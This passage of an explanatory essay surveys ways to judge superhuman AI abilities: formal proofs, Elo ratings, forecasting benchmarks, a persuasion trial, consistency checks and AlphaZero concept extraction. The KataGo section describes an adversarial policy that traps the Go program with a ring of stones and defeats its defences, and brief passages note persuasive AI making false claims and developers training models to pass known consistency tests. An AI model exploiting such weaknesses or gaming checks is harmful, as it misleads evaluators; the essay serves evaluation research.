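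A formal proof can also hide a mistake in the written one. If an AI system translates a paper into Lean and finds a gap, it may fill the gap in the formal version and leave the paper unchanged. Readers could then learn a faulty argument for a true theorem. The Navier–Stokes result has both versions, and someone still needs to compare them. Only around 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically applied his recommended tests to that code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

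### Outside mathematics

Software is the most promising field for such checks after mathematics, since Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. A program has exact rules, so people can state a property such as "no user can read another user's files" and prove that the code satisfies it. But the statement is harder to get right than in mathematics, because a company may not know everything it wants a program to do, whereas mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis means. One of Cook's readers argues that for security policies and financial contracts, writing the statement is the part that still takes a lot of human work. Making proofs easier to produce helps with this too, because people can try a statement, see what follows from it, and revise it.

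Verified software can still fail if the proof covers only part of it. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced work with the security firm Nethermind to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. People later found a bug in the system. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of it. A customer who reads "formally verified" may assume that the whole system was verified.

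Most other fields lack agreed starting points from which to prove their claims. For example, Lean can confirm that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speed, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing the fluid at that point. Only measurements can show how well they work before then. Similarly, a computer could check the calculations behind a proposed drug target, but no axioms determine whether blocking a particular molecule will help a patient.

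## Contests, forecasts and trials

When nobody can prove a claim, people can sometimes check it against what later happens. A chess program wins or loses whatever anyone thinks of its moves, and a forecast can come true even if nobody followed the reasoning behind it. Outcomes can therefore reveal a superhuman ability that no judge could have recognised from the work itself. But somebody has to set up tests with clear outcomes, wait for the results, and collect enough of them to rule out luck.

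### Ratings from contests

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how they will do against each other. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is A's actual score and K sets how quickly ratings change. If K is 20, A gains about 2 points for beating B and loses about 18 for losing.

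Only differences between ratings matter, so a program can get a rating far above any person's without playing a person. This is useful because matches against people soon stop distinguishing between strong programs. A program 800 points above the world champion should score 99.0% against the champion, and one 1,200 points above should score 99.9%. Ignoring draws, the first program would win all 20 games of a match about 82% of the time and the second about 98%, so a clean sweep would be weak evidence of which program was playing. If the two programs played each other, the stronger should score 91%, so a 20-game match would almost always identify it.

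In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the researcher David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who measures chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The grades would have matched the programs' strength for decades. By the late 1990s, they would have started to become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. Ten years later, the grades would have been meaningless, but people could still measure the programs by having them play each other.

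Manheim argues that most fields lack such opponents. Suppose an AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If doctors wrote the answer key, the correct finding is marked wrong. The cancer may become visible a year later, but only someone who follows up the patient will connect it to the scan. Treatment is even harder to check, since doctors would probably reject an unusual prescription and never learn whether it would have worked. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already because they have fewer accidents, but they keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would stay safer at much higher speeds.

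He is right about tests that people mark. But the cars and the cancer patients show that a test can work without an opponent if its outcome doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, for example, has a clear outcome and no opponent. Medicine has plenty of outcomes too, but hospitals would have to record the system's rejected advice and check it later.

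### Where a high rating misleads

An Elo rating uses one number to describe a player's strength against every opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed how badly this can fail. The researchers trained an "adversary" program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and it won 97% of its games. By the Elo formula, those games alone would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, while KataGo is far stronger than any human.

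The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The extra examples completely stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won 92% of its games with an only slightly different strategy. That training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

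For the second defence, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Switching to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that learns from games against itself may rarely meet such positions.

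The defences did make some attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply before each move, and versions released since 2024 may be safer. But an amateur can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who play normally, though its rating is a poor guide to how it performs against opponents who have studied its weaknesses. Those are the opponents that matter if an AI system has to guard a computer network.

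### How forecasts get a score

A forecast needs a question with a definite answer, such as whether a virus outbreak will affect at least five people who were not passengers on a named ship. Whoever writes the question sets a deadline and a way to settle it. When the answer is known, the question "resolves" and the forecasters receive their scores.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

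Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but a worse score of 0.30 if they claim to be certain it will happen. Partly for this reason, researchers also use the score for AI forecasters, as in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

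Luck has a large effect on the score for any single question. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.17. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.05 when an event happens and worse by 0.15 when it doesn't. Distinguishing the expected gap from luck by the usual 95% standard would take about 250 independent questions.

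Collecting that many outcomes takes time. The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the main ranking of its benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. The forecasting website Metaculus ran its spring tournament for AI systems from 7 January to 15 April 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. It published its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), on 2 September.

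Testers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about events that have already happened, but the model may have access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, lists several ways this can happen. For example, the outcome may be in the model's training data, or its search tool may return an article written after the event. Telling the model to pretend not to know the outcome does not solve the problem. The review casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, because they relied on past events.

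### AI against the best human forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building the winning system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

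The cup's hundreds of entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and one season has so few questions that luck matters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

In a separate Metaculus competition, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points per question behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimated that new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month on a similar scale, so the competition could fail to detect a lead for either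 side equal to half a year of progress.

The individual results were slightly better for people. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, but AI systems took four of the top ten places, up from one the previous season.

ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system was from the company Cassi AI. This result does not show that the systems and superforecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions will also fail to find a difference. In addition, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledged this and planned a new round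 with superforecasters for that autumn.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 test had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The firm has an obvious interest in the result, but these criticisms are fair. It also pointed out that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that the AI systems can see the market price. This may be more important for detecting superhuman ability, because an earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994.

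A system can look like an excellent forecaster by copying a good market's price, so it has to beat that price to show an ability of its own. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked this for the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 out of 527 would pass at the 5% level by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast both came close to beating the price, but nobody has shown that either can reliably beat it on these questions.

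Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of such a gain, but if 100,000 gamblers tried, one or two might well succeed. As with open problems in mathematics, a full record that included the failures would be more convincing.

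Even a clear win on these questions would leave other kinds of forecast untested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did much worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers are studying cause and effect with a strategy game because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they cannot do with a real election. Forecasts about 2050 cannot be checked against outcomes yet, but people can check whether a system's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another.

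By early December 2026, AI was roughly as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions, and much faster. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company offers its forecasts in ten minutes for a few dollars. If both had only ten minutes, AI would probably win easily.

### A trial of persuasion

Persuasion is difficult to judge because the person judging is also the person being persuaded. People who have just changed their minds tend to think they heard good arguments, whether or not they did. In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to rely on that judgement. They randomly assign people to different persuaders, measure their views before and after, and compare the average changes.

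*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

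The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in views beyond control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
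| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The figure for the coached debaters compares them with the AI models in the same experiment. Before coaching, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points on that measure.

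An average could hide one exceptionally persuasive person, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. This method pulls extreme results towards the group's average, so it could conceal a real exception. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI, luck alone would have produced about 16. The result therefore supports a claim of superhuman ability in a strong sense, at least for text chats with strangers.

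The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write human-length messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more suspicious of partners who made a larger share of false claims. A person's change of mind is therefore good evidence that an AI system is persuasive, but poor evidence that it is right.

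Stated opinions are also easy to change on a form. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the threefold ratio is uncertain, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established.

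Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, and only some participants replied.

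Hackenburg and colleagues list other limits. All the participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and they talked to strangers by text. A friend, a doctor or a speaker in the same room might do better against AI. Outside a study, people usually have more at stake than £1. Outsiders cannot read most of the conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow transcripts to be shared. It fears that people could use them to train more persuasive models.

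### Trials of superseded models

Careful trials take so long that newer models often replace the ones tested before the results appear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

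With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Partial credit was again more informative, and showed that the group with AI got slightly further in most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but they could not rule out that it had no benefit. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, so the trial revealed a gap between answering questions and helping a beginner do the work.

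The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. By early December 2026, when thezvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, the models in the trial were well over a year old. If time horizons doubled every four months, they grew about 15-fold between the end of the trial and that December. Time horizons mostly measure software tasks, so this growth does not show that newer models would help novices in a laboratory, but the trial's result gives little reassurance that they would not.

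A positive result stays informative for longer than a negative one. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested models that have since been replaced, but if those models could beat champion debaters, their successors probably can too, unless a developer has deliberately trained them to be less persuasive.

### Delay, cost and strength

| Method | Delay | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Hours or days between programs | Mostly computing | Very strong for the opponents played, weaker for others |
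| Forecasts | Weeks or months for short-range questions, decades for long-range ones | Low for AI, high for expert human forecasters | Strong only after many questions, and only for similar ones |
| Trials | Many months | High | Strong on cause and effect, but only for the people, tasks and models tested |

Hong and colleagues' trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, which would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if all 153 had attended every session. By contrast, a pair of Go programs can play thousands of games with nobody watching.

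The spring Metaculus tournament, the persuasion experiments and the biology trial each took about eight months from start to publication, long enough for time horizons to quadruple at the recent rate.

Testers could shorten the delay by keeping the human results and rerunning only the AI side. To test a new model, Hackenburg and colleagues would need new participants and a control group, but not another 56 elite debaters. The old human scores would become less reliable each year, as they have on ForecastBench, particularly if people learned to persuade or forecast with AI's help. Testers would still need to retest people occasionally, but a slightly rough result from a few weeks ago may be more useful for early warning than a precise one about a model nobody uses any more.

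## Consistency tests and concepts inside the model

A consistency test checks whether a model's answers contradict each other, so it needs no answer key and can be run before the outcome is known. For example, someone can ask a model how likely an event is to happen by 2050 and, separately, how likely it is not to happen by then. If the two answers add up to 130%, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

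### Rules that correct answers must obey

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. A tester finds questions whose right answers must be related in a particular way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must have at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The tester can apply this rule without knowing how good Argentina is.

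The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that evaluates each position on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. They tested four consistency rules and recorded how often Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions differed.

| Rule | Positions tested | Differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 200,000 generated | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
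| Playing the engine's own recommended move changes almost nothing | 400,000 from a games database | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 from the database | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 400,000 from the database | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Leela's evaluations were inconsistent by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, on about 180 of the generated boards. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move it recommended, the estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

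Leela was playing at a superhuman level with the same settings, so these contradictions show that an engine can be much better than people overall and still badly wrong about particular positions. Searching eight times as many positions per evaluation reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for awkward positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. As with the Go program KataGo, ordinary testing can miss weaknesses that a determined opponent would find.

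Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Measure of violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the answer | Largest gap between answers | 30.8% | 12.5% |
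| Some quantities can only rise, or only fall, over time | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions. GPT-4 did clearly better than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule, where part of the high violation rate comes from the scoring. The score uses a square root, so a gap of only 0.05 counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while the same gap in the check on an event and its opposite would not.

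People often disagree about the right decision in a legal case, but they may still agree on how the decisions in two cases should compare. If a model refuses a defendant bail, it should not grant bail to the same defendant with a longer criminal record. Few people would dispute this rule, although it is based on fairness rather than logic. GPT-3.5-turbo broke it for 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%).

A smaller model predicted whether cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a random fact changed its verdict only when the predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. Access to a model's internal workings can therefore make consistency tests much more effective.

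### A guaranteed loss

Bets can measure how serious a contradiction is. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. If someone sells it both tickets, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whether or not the event happens.

| Outcome | Model pays | Model receives | Result |
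|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 1.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
| The event does not happen | 1.10 | 1 | −0.10 |

The model loses 0.10 per unit of prize whatever happens, and the other person doesn't need to know anything about the event. If the model's two probabilities are p and q, it loses |p + q − 1| per unit of prize. When they add up to less than 1, the other person buys both tickets from the model instead of selling them. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

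Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a more refined version, in which the bettor trades against an automatic market that adjusts its price after each bet. The guaranteed profit is then:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 60% and 50% this is about 0.01, which is not directly comparable with the 0.10 above because the price moves against the bettor. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.06, although that pair also misses 100% by ten points. The higher score makes sense because a forecast of 1% is a much stronger claim than one of 50%, and raising it to 11% would multiply the odds by about twelve.

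### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

If more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, testers could rank forecasters on the day they made their forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ten consistency rules and forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the questions had resolved by September 2024, so they could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. A correlation near 1 between the two means that the forecasters with the worst contradictions also made the worst forecasts.

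| Measure | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Under the conditional probability rule, a forecaster who gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, must give a 20% chance that it does both. This rule was among the best guides on both sets of questions, so its success is probably not due to chance. It may work because it is hard to satisfy by being vague. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the tests on opposites and rewording but fails this one, because the rule would require a 25% chance that both events happen.

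The combined score did only slightly better than the knowledge test, so much of its correlation may reflect that more capable models do better at both. A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are rough because there were so few forecasters, and the models are long out of date. Paleka and colleagues also made 3,000 tests from questions that resolve in 2028, which could show whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods.

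When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions under one consistency rule, the forecasts did better on that rule but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question cut strong violations on opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass known consistency tests could therefore make those tests much less useful for judging its accuracy.

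*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that contradictions can still help if someone examines the reasoning behind them. Two incompatible forecasts often draw on different evidence, and comparing that evidence may reveal what one forecast missed. The paper says that language models' forecasts are usually incoherent when the models receive each question separately, so the problem evidently persists in newer models.

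Consistency tests are limited mainly because a model can be consistently wrong. An engine that called every chess position a draw would pass all four tests that Leela sometimes failed. A forecaster that confused two candidates could obey every law of probability and still favour the wrong one. Passing many tests is therefore only modest evidence of accuracy and cannot by itself establish a superhuman ability, although failing one does prove a mistake.

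### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Consistency tests also reveal little about any knowledge a model contains that people lack. Interpretability researchers can look for such knowledge directly by studying the calculations inside the model. The best-known example concerns AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search several moves ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside the network, although its training included no human games.

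In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, chose different moves. The choice of move in these positions probably depends on something the program learned late in training. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that the search chose and some worse sequences that it had rejected.

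The network turns each position into a long list of numbers at each layer. The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights on one of these lists. The weighted total had to be higher throughout the preferred sequence than in the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Among the sets that met this condition, they favoured those with the most zeros.

Suppose, for example, that a list has only three numbers, which are 3, 5 and 2 in the preferred sequence and 3, 1 and 4 in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives totals of 5 and 1, which separates the two sequences. One of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 numbers, so weights can easily separate a few sequences without representing anything useful.

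The researchers therefore first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They found further positions where the same weights separated good plans from bad ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the earlier version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

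The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns in each. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is a reasonable test of whether people play in a certain way, but it could also pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use.

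### Teaching four grandmasters

To find out whether people could learn the surviving concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

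| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The larger error makes the evidence weaker, though the gain would still be unlikely to come from luck alone.

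In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, although the detour seems to waste a move. White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept, then two of four new ones.

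The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts, so the four may have learned to look for strange moves in general, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They think the first is less likely with top players, who already search for unusual ideas. The student program did have such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts are specific is stronger for the program than for the grandmasters.

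Even so, the study offers a way to recognise knowledge that people lack before anyone can put it into words. The researchers could check whether an idea helped the grandmasters predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, so they did not have to judge whether it sounded profound. But they looked only for concepts that a student could learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Schut and colleagues' filters would probably discard many of these along with the noise, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

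Chess is an unusually favourable case. Contests had already shown that AlphaZero was stronger than any person, so agreeing with its moves was a sensible goal. Its search supplied good and bad plans to compare, and an answer for every new puzzle. The researchers also had centuries of recorded chess knowledge to compare with AlphaZero's, earlier versions of the program to use as students, and experts used to learning from puzzles. A model that proposes drug targets has no equivalent of the search, and a laboratory might need years to produce the answers for one set of puzzles. Outsiders cannot fully repeat even the chess study, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

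### Language models and scientific models

Later work has mostly addressed parts of the problem. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess model built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method could not detect.

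For language models, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having the model teach people a concept through examples and quizzes. Researchers would then test whether the learner could predict how the model would classify new cases. This resembles the grandmasters' experiment and has the same limitation, because someone could learn to predict a model's mistakes just as well. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that models have and people don't. Both papers offer proposals rather than demonstrations of new knowledge. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still cites the AlphaZero study as its example of people learning from a superhuman model, which suggests that comparable successes are rare.

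Work on scientific models has gone further, with mixed results. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) studied a model trained on gene activity in individual cells, and claims to have extracted a usable algorithm related to how blood cells form. According to the paper, this is the first competitive algorithm extracted from the internals of such a large, general-purpose model. An algorithm is more practical than a list of interesting features because other researchers can run it on new data and compare it with existing methods.

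*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes a less encouraging case, in which patterns inside a biological model reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. The paper's general objection is that interpretability explains the model, not the world. A model can predict well by relying on a coincidence in its data, and a researcher who extracts that coincidence learns only about the model. This distinction matters less in chess, because the rules AlphaZero trained on define the whole game.

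Researchers looking for new scientific concepts often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to models that process images. Because there is no known answer to check a new finding against, the researchers tested whether the method could rediscover known concepts. Rediscovering them shows that the method can find real concepts, but not that the unfamiliar features it finds are also real.

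In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders on models trained on clinical data, hoping to find early signs of disease that doctors have overlooked. Their system automatically describes each feature in clinical terms and assesses its value for research. If a feature appears to predict heart failure, for example, researchers can check whether it does so for patients at other hospitals. Even if it does, they would need an experiment or a trial to find out whether it reflects a cause of the disease or only accompanies it.

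## Expert review of work beyond the reviewer

Much of what AI produces comes without a formal proof or a measurable outcome, so experts have to read it and judge it themselves. They check whether the steps are sound, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. All three checks get harder when the model is better at the subject than the reviewer is.

Reviewers rarely check every step, even in human work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). This can work because experts know where people tend to go wrong. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, newspapers celebrated before a reviewer found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. An author more capable than the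 reviewers may make mistakes where none of them would think to look.

A reviewer judges novelty by comparing a result with the work they know or can find, but a model may have been trained on far more. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Astra's solutions to ten open problems and said there had been no progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts then spent days on the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

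Importance is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what other people will later do with the result. A reviewer who doesn't fully understand a method will struggle to predict where else it might be useful.

### When good writing stops being a clue

One of reviewers' best shortcuts for spotting bad proofs was the quality of the writing. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, so an experienced reader could quickly dismiss many bad proofs. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

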